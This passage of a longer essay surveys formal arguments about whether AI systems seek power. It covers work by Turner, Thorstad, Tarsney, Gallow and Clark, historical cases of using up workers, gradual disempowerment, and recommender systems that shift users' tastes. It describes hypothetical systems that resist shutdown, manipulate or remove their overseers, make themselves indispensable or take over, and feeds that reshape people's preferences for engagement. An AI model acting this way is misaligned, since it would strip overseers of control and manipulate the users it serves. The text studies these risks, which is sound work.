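The natural reply is that states matter only if they differ in something the agent's goal measures. For a system that counts paperclips, nine ways of counting sheep all score the same, so they amount to one ending. The paperclip system then still has a reason to stay on, since it can make clips only while it is running. But this reply abandons the original argument, because it relies on what this particular goal requires, not on the 3-in-4 count. Anyone who defends convergence this way has to make some claim about the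 goals that systems will actually have.

Thorstad's other main objection is that shuffled versions of a machine's reward function are evidence about its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Suppose a machine gives Off a score of 3 and every other ending less. Most shuffled versions of its reward function favour staying on, but the machine maximises the version it has. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more criminal versions of him, but none of this makes it likely that he could have turned out that way.

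Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some shuffles may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but write that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies in the 2024 paper that this difficulty has to be argued for, and that a theory that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgment.

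He is right that the count is weak evidence about any actual machine. But nearly every useful job requires a running system, so a company has little use for a delivery robot that ranks being off above every other outcome. The way people choose objectives may therefore make staying on useful for a larger share of them than the 3-in-4 count suggests, at least until the job is done. This falls far short of showing that a robot would resist someone trying to switch it off. A robot with one parcel to deliver gains nothing by staying on after delivering it, unless its objective rewards something further.

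### What a random goal favours

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. According to Clark's account of his paper, choosing her desires at random makes some choices more likely but guarantees none. Thorstad (2024) reports that Gallow finds biases towards preserving options, keeping current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Survival is not among those he lists, and Clark quotes Gallow as concluding that we should not give "better than even odds" to Sia's making choices that promote her own survival.

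Whether most goals favour survival depends partly on how outcomes are counted. In Pac-Man, the game ends when the player dies, so death is one outcome among thousands. But many different futures could follow when someone switches off a computer, and an agent whose goal concerns the whole world may care a great deal which of them happens. Treating shutdown as a single outcome therefore builds much of the result into the model.

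Gallow also questions whether an agent that tends to keep its options open would therefore disempower people. Thorstad (2026) reports his argument that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. An agent may also be disposed to keep an option available without being disposed to make it as secure as possible.

### Convergence without shuffling

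Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's 2024 paper, and cites Nate Sharadin as a sceptic about convergence arguments more generally. Tarsney grants that nobody had produced a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal. The existing theorems assume particular kinds of reward or environments, and he tries to improve on them with fewer assumptions.

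Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives it a *lottery*, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The agent assigns a score to each outcome and chooses the strategy with the highest expected score. Tarsney supposes that we know almost nothing about these scores. He assumes that rearranging them among the outcomes gives an equally likely assignment, that no region of possible assignments has zero probability, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

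Tarsney says that one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the stronger position, because the agent can still do anything it could have done from the weaker one, and for some goals one of the additional lotteries is better. If the stronger position extends the available lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

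This argument does not depend on relabelling outcomes, so Dreamland is much less of a problem for it. Neither Dreamland nor the set of A, B and C includes the other, and the definition does not rank them. But an agent that can still choose between the two has more power than one that has already committed to either. The argument also covers survival without counting endings. An agent that stays alive could do nothing, and with some idealisation, doing nothing gives it the same lottery as being dead. Free information works similarly, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

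Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary, but says they have consequences. An agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some risk to reach it. His results do not show how much risk, which matters a great deal for how dangerous such an agent would be.

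He also considers definitions that allow relabelling, as the theorem of Turner and colleagues does. If one position offers a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries plus others, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely. The result therefore holds only in a weaker form, unless the relabelled copy lies wholly inside the larger set without touching its boundary.

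### Agents that are easy or hard to please

The conditions in these proofs are hard to meet, and real choices nearly always involve giving something up. An engineer who moves to the capital can take jobs she could not take at home, but can no longer walk to her mother's house. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict, on these minimal assumptions, which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

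His proof compares two positions an agent could be in. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a score of 1 and the fourth a score of 0. Its expected score is 1 in the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0. Its expected score is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second, where it can favour the good outcome.

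Agents want the kind of power that suits their goals. One agent might want protection against a rare disaster, while another wants help in reaching a rare success. Without knowing how common each kind of agent is, we can't say which of these a randomly chosen agent would prefer. Knowing only that a system "seeks power" is therefore often not enough to predict what it will do.

An agent's choices become easier to predict as the power available to it grows. *Absolute power*, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can secure its favourite outcome, whatever that is, so no agent in the model prefers any other position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The agent no longer has to choose between protecting against disaster and pursuing success, because it can do both.

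Whether it is worth trying for such power still depends on what the agent expects if it doesn't try. Suppose an agent values absolute power at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If it expects 0.5 from leaving things as they are, it should try when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If it expects 0.95, it needs a chance above 95 per cent. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for total control and the attempt is risky. It is more informative about an agent with a good chance of overpowering everyone else, which is also the case that worries people most.

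In Tarsney's sense of power, one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so willing to go along with each other that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and will not give way, because each can then get what they want only if the others cannot prevent it. A narrow optimiser that competes with people for the same resources is in that situation. Tarsney leaves it to future work to establish formally when gaining power means taking it from others.

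### Starting from the goal a system has

Clark's argument begins with a capable system that already has a goal and treats it as settled. If people can revoke the goal, the system might not achieve it. Suppose the chance of that is one in ten and an interrupted project is worth nothing. Removing the possibility of interruption then raises the expected result from 90 to 100 per cent of what the system could achieve, whether it is proving theorems or making paperclips. This calculation does not involve choosing goals at random, so Gallow's doubts about how to choose them do not affect it.

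A system whose goal depends on the welfare of the people who can override it is an exception. So is a system that expects an override to correct its mistakes. If engineers tend to stop it only when it has misunderstood its task, their ability to stop it raises its expected score, so it has reason to protect that ability. The argument therefore applies only to systems that are confident in both their goal and their competence.

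Clark adds that even a correct concern for human welfare may not protect people's control over the system. A machine that aims at everyone's well-being has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may still have reason to prevent anyone from ever using the override, for instance by making itself indispensable or by influencing the few people who can use it. Any harm to those few would count for little in everyone's combined welfare. Such a machine could use its overseers as a means to its goal even though that goal includes their welfare, whereas the usual examples involve goals that leave people out.

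The single-author preprint rests on strong assumptions, and Clark acknowledges disagreement about how common settled goals are. The size of the incentive is also uncertain, and Clark writes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." A system might respond to the threat of an override by removing its overseers, complying with them, influencing them or making itself too useful to stop, depending on the drawbacks of each option.

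### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In one of their examples, an agent can go left, where two endings are easy to find, or right, where there are three. But two of the endings on the right each require one exact action out of so many that the agent will almost certainly never discover them. An optimal agent therefore has more power on the right, but a real learner has more on the left because it can realistically find only one of the endings on the right. Similarly, everyone could in principle choose the winning lottery numbers, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win.

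Later work deals with systems closer to real ones. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Clark also describes a 2022 result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that covers a broad class of decision-makers, including ones that aren't optimal, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them from one goal to another. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár consider only the goals consistent with a system's training, rather than every conceivable goal. They argue that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. As Clark points out, though, their result comes from analysis, not experiment, and it assumes that training gives the system such a goal.

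Experiments cited by Thorstad (2026) show that training can produce the wrong goal. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also began to pursue keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were abundant, cut them down as fast as it could and deforested new environments. Each had learned to pursue something that went along with success during training and was narrower than what its designers wanted, rather than a random variation on the intended goal.

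Thorstad replies that these agents were very simple, and that systems trained on far more varied material, such as language models, are less likely to make such crude mistakes. He also argues that the degree of misalignment matters, since a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but would hardly disempower humanity to get more of it. In his 2024 paper, he objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

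The theorems also leave out motives that could matter. Tarsney notes that an agent might have a direct aversion to seeking power, strong enough to outweigh power's usefulness. If we know nothing about an agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, and the two cancel out. But developers can train a system to have the aversion and test whether it does. Clark treats it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a loss at all. If they do not, the incentive that the theorems describe may not affect their behaviour.

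## When it pays to keep people, use them up or do without them

The arguments about power treat people mainly as owners of resources or as a threat. But a system may also need people's work. Like the factory whose injured workers produced less, it then has a reason to look after them, but only as far as this serves its goal. How much care does so depends partly on the price of replacing them.

### The price of a replacement

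Suppose an owner can work people at either of two paces. At the gentle pace, a worker produces 10 a year for 20 years. At the harsh pace, a worker produces 14 a year for 7 years and is then dead or too worn out to continue. Each replacement costs the owner *R*. Ignoring upkeep and interest, the average yearly returns are:

Gentle pace: 10 − *R*/20

Harsh pace: 14 − *R*/7

The harsh pace yields 4 more a year than the gentle pace, but the owner has to buy replacements more often. The harsh pace returns more if *R* is below 560/13, or about 43. When *R* is 20, the gentle pace returns 9 a year and the harsh pace 11.1. When *R* is 60, the gentle pace returns 7 and the harsh pace 5.4.

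The owner feels the same about his workers at either price. The harsh pace shortens each of their working lives by 13 years, but he notices only the cost of replacing them.

If the gentle pace requires 2 a year more in food and rest, the threshold rises and the harsh pace wins whenever *R* is below about 65. Interest at 10 per cent raises the original threshold only to about 45. Who pays for the replacement matters much more. A manager who stays for three years and earns a share of output prefers the harsh pace, because he gets 42 units from each worker instead of 30. The size of *R* doesn't affect his choice if somebody else pays it. But if workers can't be replaced at any price, an owner who stays gets 200 units from each worker at the gentle pace and only 98 at the harsh one.

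### Sugar slavery before and after 1807

In *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade* (1788), John Newton recalls a conversation from 1751, when he was captain of a slave ship, with the Antigua planter who was selling his captives. The planter told him that planters had calculated whether it was cheaper to give enslaved people moderate work and enough food to reach old age, or to strain them to the utmost and buy new people when they wore out. They found the second much cheaper. The planter said he could name several estates where an enslaved person seldom lived longer than nine years.

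Newton was by then a clergyman who wanted Parliament to end the trade. He was writing from memory after 37 years, had not seen the figures himself, and warned readers that he could no longer always separate what he had seen from what he had heard. His story is good evidence that planters talked about people in this way, but weaker evidence of what their calculations contained.

Captains usually had some reason to keep captives alive, since they could sell them. But Newton mentions a ship whose crew threw more than a hundred people into the sea when fresh water ran short. If those people had died on board, the ship's owners would have borne the loss, but drowning them passed it to the insurers. The ship was almost certainly the *Zong*, whose crew did this in 1781.

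In the formulas above, *R*/20 and *R*/7 are what accountants call depreciation, the yearly loss in an asset's value as it wears out. Rosenthal's *Accounting for Slavery* (2018) uses plantation records from the Caribbean and the American South to show how owners managed people by numbers. Owners experimented with moving workers from crop to crop and planned their meals and lodging. According to Harvard Magazine's *When Capital Trumps Labor* (2018), they also used depreciation and standard forms for comparing plantations, and tracked workers as "inputs of production". Rosenthal argues that such accounting flourished because planters owned their workers. According to a review of her book, *Compte rendu de C. Rosenthal, 'Accounting for Slavery'*, ownership protected planters from the labour turnover that northern factories faced.

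Careful accounting could give slaveholders a reason to limit cruelty. Another reviewer, whose piece appears beside a review of *Appealing for Liberty*, points out that overwork or severe punishment could reduce an enslaved person's value by more than the extra output was worth. The reviewer suggests that planters who planned for the shorter term had less reason to care about this loss, which may explain why sugar work was especially brutal.

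In 1807, Parliament outlawed British slave trading from Africa. Planters in Jamaica could still buy people from one another, but they could no longer legally import captives to replace those who died. Future workers had to be born on the island and survive a childhood in which they produced little. If planters had been wearing people out because replacements were cheap, the ban gave them a reason to stop.

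Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, finds signs that many slaveholders were maintaining the people they enslaved as long-term capital. Jamaica registered everyone enslaved there in 1817, with their age and origin, and recorded changes every third year until 1832. Ward separated people born in Africa from people born on the island and found that deaths exceeded births mainly because the last African-born generation was growing old. Some historians instead take the widening gap between deaths and births to mean that treatment was getting worse. By the late 1820s, the locally born population was replacing itself. Infants and young children were surviving at considerably higher rates, although they would not be able to do productive work for years.

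Evidence on height supports him. In *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery*, Ward (2018) examined the recorded heights of runaways and former slaves detained in Jamaican workhouses between 1788 and 1838. Adults born in Jamaica became taller over the period, and the gap between them and shorter African-born adults widened. The records have gaps, especially on age, and overrepresent townspeople, but Ward checked them against estate records and evidence from other islands. He attributes the improvement to deliberate policy by slaveholders.

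Besides the end of the trade, planters faced pressure from the campaign against slavery, which began in the 1780s, and from the British government, which started supervising reforms in 1823. The older historians whom Ward defends also dated the improvement from the later eighteenth century, when planters could still buy captives. Some planters may have been trying to keep Parliament out of their affairs. A comparison with Cuba or Brazil, which went on importing people, would help separate the two motives. The Jamaican evidence fits the wear-out model but does not isolate the effect of *R*.

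The improvement also stopped roughly where we would expect from the model. Planters gained when enslaved people lived longer and had healthier children, but not when they worked shorter hours or were freed. In Demerara, now part of Guyana, enslaved people complained that reform had made their work longer and harder. In December 1831, enslaved people in north-western Jamaica rose in revolt and damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates, though Ward finds no general worsening of conditions beforehand. Planters had reason to keep people alive as inputs, but those who fought for their freedom were obstacles, and the militia and the army reportedly killed around 500 people while suppressing the revolt.

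### Rubber quotas in the Congo Free State

The companies that collected rubber in the Congo Free State, unlike slave-owning planters, did not have to buy the people they worked to death. King Leopold II of Belgium held this territory as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. The invention of the pneumatic tyre had greatly increased demand for rubber, and in 1892 Leopold gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the exclusive right to collect it in two large river basins. He was a majority shareholder in both.

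*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the system worked. European agents counted the men in each village and set a quota of about 4 kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. In one area, men spent around 10 days out of every 14 in the forest to meet the quota. The agents' pay depended on rubber production. Armed sentries whipped or killed people who fell short and held their families for ransom. They also imprisoned village chiefs, including 44 around a single post in July 1902.

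In the wear-out example, these companies would have an *R* close to zero. They did not buy the villagers, could not sell them and did not raise their children. Each death left fewer people to collect rubber, but most of that loss would come in later years, in which the companies had little interest. The rubber came from a delicate vine, and plantations elsewhere would soon be serious competitors. By 1905, the region's rubber was nearly exhausted, and in 1906 both companies left. Villagers who spent most of their time in the forest could not tend their fields, so harvests failed, and hungry people died more easily of disease.

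Even the severed hands for which the regime became notorious were partly a way of saving ammunition. Soldiers had to produce a hand for every bullet they used, as evidence that they had not wasted it. One survivor told investigators that sentries had cut off a woman's hands while she was still alive.

Historians estimate that about 10 million people, roughly half the population, died in Congo between 1880 and 1920. This figure covers a longer period and a much larger area than the two concessions, so it does not measure the effect of their quotas. Lowes and Montero have firmer evidence on a narrower question, whether people who live just inside the concessions' borders now differ from people just outside. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Europeans knew little of the interior when Leopold granted the concessions, so the contracts defined them by river basins.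 Villages just inside and just outside a border should therefore have been similar beforehand. Lowes and Montero checked rainfall, land quality, disease, earlier population density and exposure to the Atlantic slave trade, and found no clear jump at the border. If people on the two sides differ now, the concessions are the likely cause.

Among people surveyed in 2007 and 2014 within 100 kilometres of the borders, those just inside the former concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than those just outside (the average is about 5) and were about 26 per cent less wealthy. Women and children ranked about 9 percentile points lower in height for their age. The gaps remain when Lowes and Montero leave out the places closest to the border, and are larger than those at the edges of most other major river basins in the country. Places near posts that collected more rubber also do worse today,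 as one would expect if the extraction did the harm, although this is only a correlation.

The companies had killed or replaced chiefs who resisted them, which may help explain why the damage lasted. Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town near one of the old borders. Chiefs in villages inside the former concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and less likely to maintain roads and schools. People whose families came from those villages were more trusting and more willing to share, perhaps because they had to rely on each other instead of their chiefs.

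People on both sides of the border lived under Leopold, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm he did to all of them. It also can't show what the agents felt, so evidence about their motives has to come from the quotas and the pay, which gave an agent a reason to use violence whether or not he hated anyone.

### What racism added

The profit motive can explain how hard an owner works people once he has them in his power, but not why he could treat these particular people as something to use up. Newton discusses two excuses. He expected some defender of the trade to argue that the treatment of captive women on slave ships would be cruel in Europe, but that African women lacked the finer feelings. People had also often told him that Africans deserved little compassion because parents there commonly sold their children. Newton, who had lived in Sherbro, in what is now Sierra Leone, rejected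 both claims. He had never heard of a parent selling a child while he was there.

Because of beliefs like these, traders and planters gave little or no weight to the suffering of Africans in decisions they would have made differently if the captives had been English. Racism also made it easier to find people willing to do the work. The Congo companies, which faced a similar problem, recruited most of their sentries from other parts of the country so that they would be willing to attack the villagers. Those sentries were African themselves, so differences other than race could also make violence easier.

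Some of the cruelty went beyond what was profitable. Newton knew a captain who boasted that, after putting down a revolt, he had carefully worked out how to make the rebels' deaths as painful as possible. Terror might deter another revolt, but Newton blamed revenge and hearts hardened by long familiarity with suffering. Crews also raped captive women, which earned the owners nothing. Captains could have prevented this but too seldom did. The phrase "without hostile goals" therefore fits the owners' calculations better than many of the men who carried them out.

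It fits Newton himself fairly well. He writes that he never had a scruple about the trade while he was in it, and that he tried to treat captives as humanely as his own safety allowed. He later thought that "inattention and interest" had kept people from seeing the evil. He also believed that the trade destroyed people's moral sense. If so, the business partly produced the contempt for captives that it also depended on.

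### Comparative advantage and the living wage

Planters and rubber companies needed workers. Even if machines could do everything better than people, people might still have something to sell. The reason is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade when one of them is better at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo made it famous in 1817.

Suppose a machine can make either 100 circuit boards or 10 shirts in an hour, while a person can make either 1 circuit board or 1 shirt. The machine gives up 10 boards for each shirt it makes, and the person gives up only 1. If the person makes shirts and sells them to the machine's owner for 5 boards each, both gain. The owner gets a shirt for 5 boards instead of 10, and the person gets 5 boards for an hour's work instead of 1.

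This result guarantees that trade leaves the person no worse off than she would be on her own, with whatever land and tools she has, but not that she can live on the proceeds. The owner will never pay more than 10 boards for a shirt, because the machine can make a shirt instead of 10 boards. As machines become more productive, 10 boards may buy very little food. Machines also need land and energy, and competition for these can raise the price of food. If an hour's work earns at most 50 cents and a day's food costs 20 dollars, there are still gains from trade, but she will starve even if she works around the clock.

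A person who still had land could stop trading and grow her own food. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that both sides keep what they own, and a system powerful enough to take the land need not buy anything from the person living on it. Employing people also involves supervision, mistakes and some risk of interference, which can cancel out all the gains from their work. Horses could still do useful work after the tractor arrived, but farmers kept far fewer of them because the work no longer paid for the feed.

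People may keep wanting human nurses, teachers and musicians no matter what machines can do. That would support wages as long as the people who want human workers have money to spend.

### When firms and governments stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the problem from wages to influence. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, people lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed, and may find it harder to protect themselves through their votes and spending. These losses can reinforce each other. A firm that replaces its staff may gain an advantage over one that does not, and can spend some of the profit on lobbying for laws that suit it.

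In this account, people can suffer without anyone wanting them to and without an AI seizing control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without any single dramatic advance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out one version as a flowchart, in which capable AI comes into widespread use and displaces people from economically viable jobs until they cannot afford to meet their basic needs. A flowchart can show that each step might follow from the previous one, but not that it will. The paper identifies an opportunity to intervene near the end of the chain by making sure that people's needs are met.

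In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) draw a comparison with countries that live on oil or minerals. A government that depends on taxing people's work gains from educating them and keeping them healthy, but it gains much less from this if its money comes from oil. Drago and Laine expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, to weaken the incentive to invest in people in the same way. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago compared AGI to coal and oil rather than to the plough or the steam engine, because only very wealthy actors can develop it and a few of them will control it. Drago and Laine also warn that today's hierarchy could become permanent, since people without capital would be unable to work their way up.

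Resource-rich states only partly support this analogy. Carnegie Council's *The Resource Curse* (2007) describes how people take raw materials from some of the world's poorest populations by stealth and force, and sell them to consumers who don't know this. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and spends heavily on its citizens. So do some Gulf monarchies, although they hardly tax their citizens' incomes and give them little say. Statistical studies differ on how much oil itself makes governments worse. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, quoted in an online comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, wrote in 1997 that economies and institutions shape each other. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which probably matters more than the oil.

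The Congo concessions are clearer evidence for one part of the argument. Collecting rubber required no training and hardly any equipment, and the rivers already provided transport. The companies therefore made no productive investments in the area, whereas some colonial enterprises elsewhere built infrastructure because their business needed it. But the Congo companies still depended on huge amounts of labour, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how rulers would treat people whose work they did not need.

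Rich countries already support many such people. Pensioners draw large sums from governments and mostly do no paid work, but no serious party proposes to let them starve. They vote and own property, and younger people care about them and expect to grow old too. A democracy could similarly give everyone a share of what machines produce. Kulveit and colleagues reply that voting might itself become less effective as governments depend less on citizens. If Norway is a guide, people would do better to secure their share while employers and governments still need them.

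*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment could bring down governments or destroy the demand that pays for data centres, and AI development might stall well before people became helpless. The upheaval could itself also do a great deal of harm.

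### The cost of leaving Earth some sunlight

If people had no work worth buying and no power to insist on anything, their survival would depend on how much a powerful system had to give up to leave them alone. That could be very little. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, given its radius of about 6,370 kilometres and its distance of about 150 million kilometres from the Sun. Some people conclude from this that a superintelligence with a whole solar system to use would not bother with Earth.

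Yudkowsky replies to them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. To let sunlight reach Earth, it would have to leave a gap, losing about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sunlight it could collect. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not give up even this small share just because it has so much, as Arnault would not give you $77 just because he is rich.

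The argument works for a system that gives people no weight, since nothing in its objective makes up for the lost light. But if its score is the share of sunlight it collects plus a bonus *w* if humanity survives, it will leave the gap whenever *w* is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Arnault does spend money on things he values. In 2019, his family and his company pledged €200 million towards rebuilding Notre-Dame cathedral.

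Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has argued that an AI might well have this much concern for people, since humans care a little about many weaker creatures and AI systems learn from what humans write and do. A concern one billionth as strong as its main goal would be enough for the system to leave Earth its sunlight. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has also defended the view that slight concern could save many people. A LessWrong commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, agrees that superintelligences that did not care about people would not spare Earth, but disputes that they would not care.

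Soares, like Yudkowsky, doubts that a system that cared slightly about humans would care in the right way. Letting eight billion people live as they please might take more resources than another option, or appeal to the system less. It might instead keep recordings of their brains, or a small captive population that it bred to be more agreeable, much as people who were fond of wolves bred some of them into pugs.

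Trade is the other possible reason to spare people. Comparative advantage gives a superintelligence little reason to do so, because it could gain more by taking Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange. Christiano and Greenblatt have considered less ordinary bargains. A system that was not yet sure of winning might promise to spare people in return for their cooperation, but it would have to keep its word after it no longer needed anyone's help. It might also expect to deal with other powerful civilisations, some of which might reward it for having treated humanity well, though those civilisations may not exist.

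The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion also applies only to a system that already has collectors all around the Sun. A system that had just taken control would have little except Earth, and its factories and power stations could make the planet uninhabitable before the system had expanded beyond it. Building more slowly would delay everything that came afterwards. Greenblatt accepts that many people could also die in the takeover itself, even if the system were willing to leave the survivors alone.

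The system might lose more by leaving people free than by leaving them sunlight. If the freedom to build a rival gave people a one-in-a-million chance of taking everything from the system, its expected loss would be over 2,000 times what it would lose by leaving them the light. A slight concern for people might not be enough to make it accept that risk. But it could avoid most of the risk without killing anyone, by making sure that people never again had the means to threaten it.

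## How people become levers for engagement, sales and approval

A company that no longer needs people's work may still need their clicks, purchases or votes. People who supply these are levers, like the voters the dam company targeted with advertisements about blackouts. A system can get more from them by offering what they already want or by changing what they want, and an objective that counts only clicks doesn't distinguish between the two.

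### Ten unappealing items

Suppose a recommender system, the software that picks which posts or videos someone sees, has a user who clicks on 50 per cent of the items it shows her. It could first show her ten less appealing items, which she would click on only 30 per cent of the time. These would shift her taste, and from then on she would click on 80 per cent of what it showed her.

Over ten items, the push gets 3 clicks instead of 5. Over 100 items, it gets 75 instead of 50, since she clicks on 3 of the first ten and 72 of the other 90. Its total moves ahead at the 17th item. A system that plans 100 items ahead will therefore change her taste, while one with the same objective that plans only ten ahead will leave it alone.

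To get 75 clicks without changing her, the system would have to match her existing taste so well that she clicked on three items in four. That might require much better data about her, or videos that nobody has made yet. The system can change her by showing her just ten unappealing items and losing two clicks.

Even if the new taste wears off and the system has to start again, the push gains clicks overall as long as each change lasts for at least seven items. The push also doesn't have to work on everyone. If a third of users disliked the first ten items so much that they left for good, the average would still be 51 clicks per user.

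This calculation leaves out whether she would have wanted the new taste. She may be grateful for it, as people sometimes are when they have learned to like opera, but the figures would be the same if her new taste were for conspiracy theories.

### Short-sighted systems and long plans

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a similar choice for a system that developers score on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by getting better at predicting or by making its users easier to predict, which includes driving some of them away. A system that learns only from the current click isn't rewarded for changing its users. The incentive to change them still exists, but the paper describes it as hidden from the system.

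Changing how recommenders are trained can increase their effect on people's interests. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news service whose simulated readers grew more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and used the service more if they liked what they saw. Each recommender was trained only for immediate results. In some runs, 20 recommenders trained side by side, and every ten steps copies of the most accurate fifth replaced the least accurate fifth. Accuracy improved faster in these runs, but readers' interests also moved further from where they had started, and the mix of readers changed faster.

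The experiment shows that selection can favour systems that change people even if none of those systems plans ahead. A company makes much the same kind of selection when it tries out several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the most engaging one. The experiment is not evidence of how changeable real people are, because its readers were designed to be changeable.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders using simulated users. The far-sighted system scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. Both moved users away from their original tastes and towards tastes that made their choices more predictable, but the far-sighted system moved them further. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the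 short-sighted system.

In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues also test a remedy, giving the far-sighted system extra credit for items that users would have valued under their original tastes, or under the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. The recommendations' value, judged by users' original tastes, rose to 6.21, but engagement fell to 5.28, about 30 per cent below the unrestricted system. A company that depends on advertising would need a reason other than revenue to adopt the remedy. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to change people, and they acknowledge that real settings may not all be like that.

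Making recommenders plan less far ahead can prevent some harmful influence but encourage other kinds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. In the first, a user called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one initially loses the system 100 points. But it converts him, and each later one gains 100. The system comes out ahead from the third step onwards, so a short enough planning horizon prevents this influence. The second example is clickbait, which gains a click now but loses the user's trust later. Only a short-sighted system has reason to use it, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

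The deeper difficulty is deciding which version of Bob the system should please. If it goes by his tastes at the start, it leaves him alone if he starts as a sceptic, but pulls him back whenever he has doubts if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. If it goes by his tastes at the end, it can satisfy him by changing what he wants. The 2024 paper likens this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues examine eight such rules and find fault with all of them. The most cautious one permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In Bob's case that permits no influence, and a similar rule could stop a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing its job.

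### What ranking by engagement selects

These models show that changing people can help a system reach its goal. Evidence about real feeds comes from people who agreed to let researchers inspect or rearrange what they saw.

In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February of that year, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in the United States for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the top ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

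The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24, and left readers feeling slightly worse about that side, by 0.17. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown, users rated tweets from the ranked feed barely higher overall than those from the chronological feed, and rated its political tweets lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. Engagement was a proxy for what users valued, but ranking by it showed them political tweets they valued less.

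Milli and colleagues also reordered the collected tweets by what people said they wanted. The result was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore solves only part of the problem, at least with so few tweets to choose from.

This audit shows that ranking by engagement uses reactions people already have, but it doesn't show that the feed has effects on people that last after they read a tweet.

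### Why the feed experiments disagree

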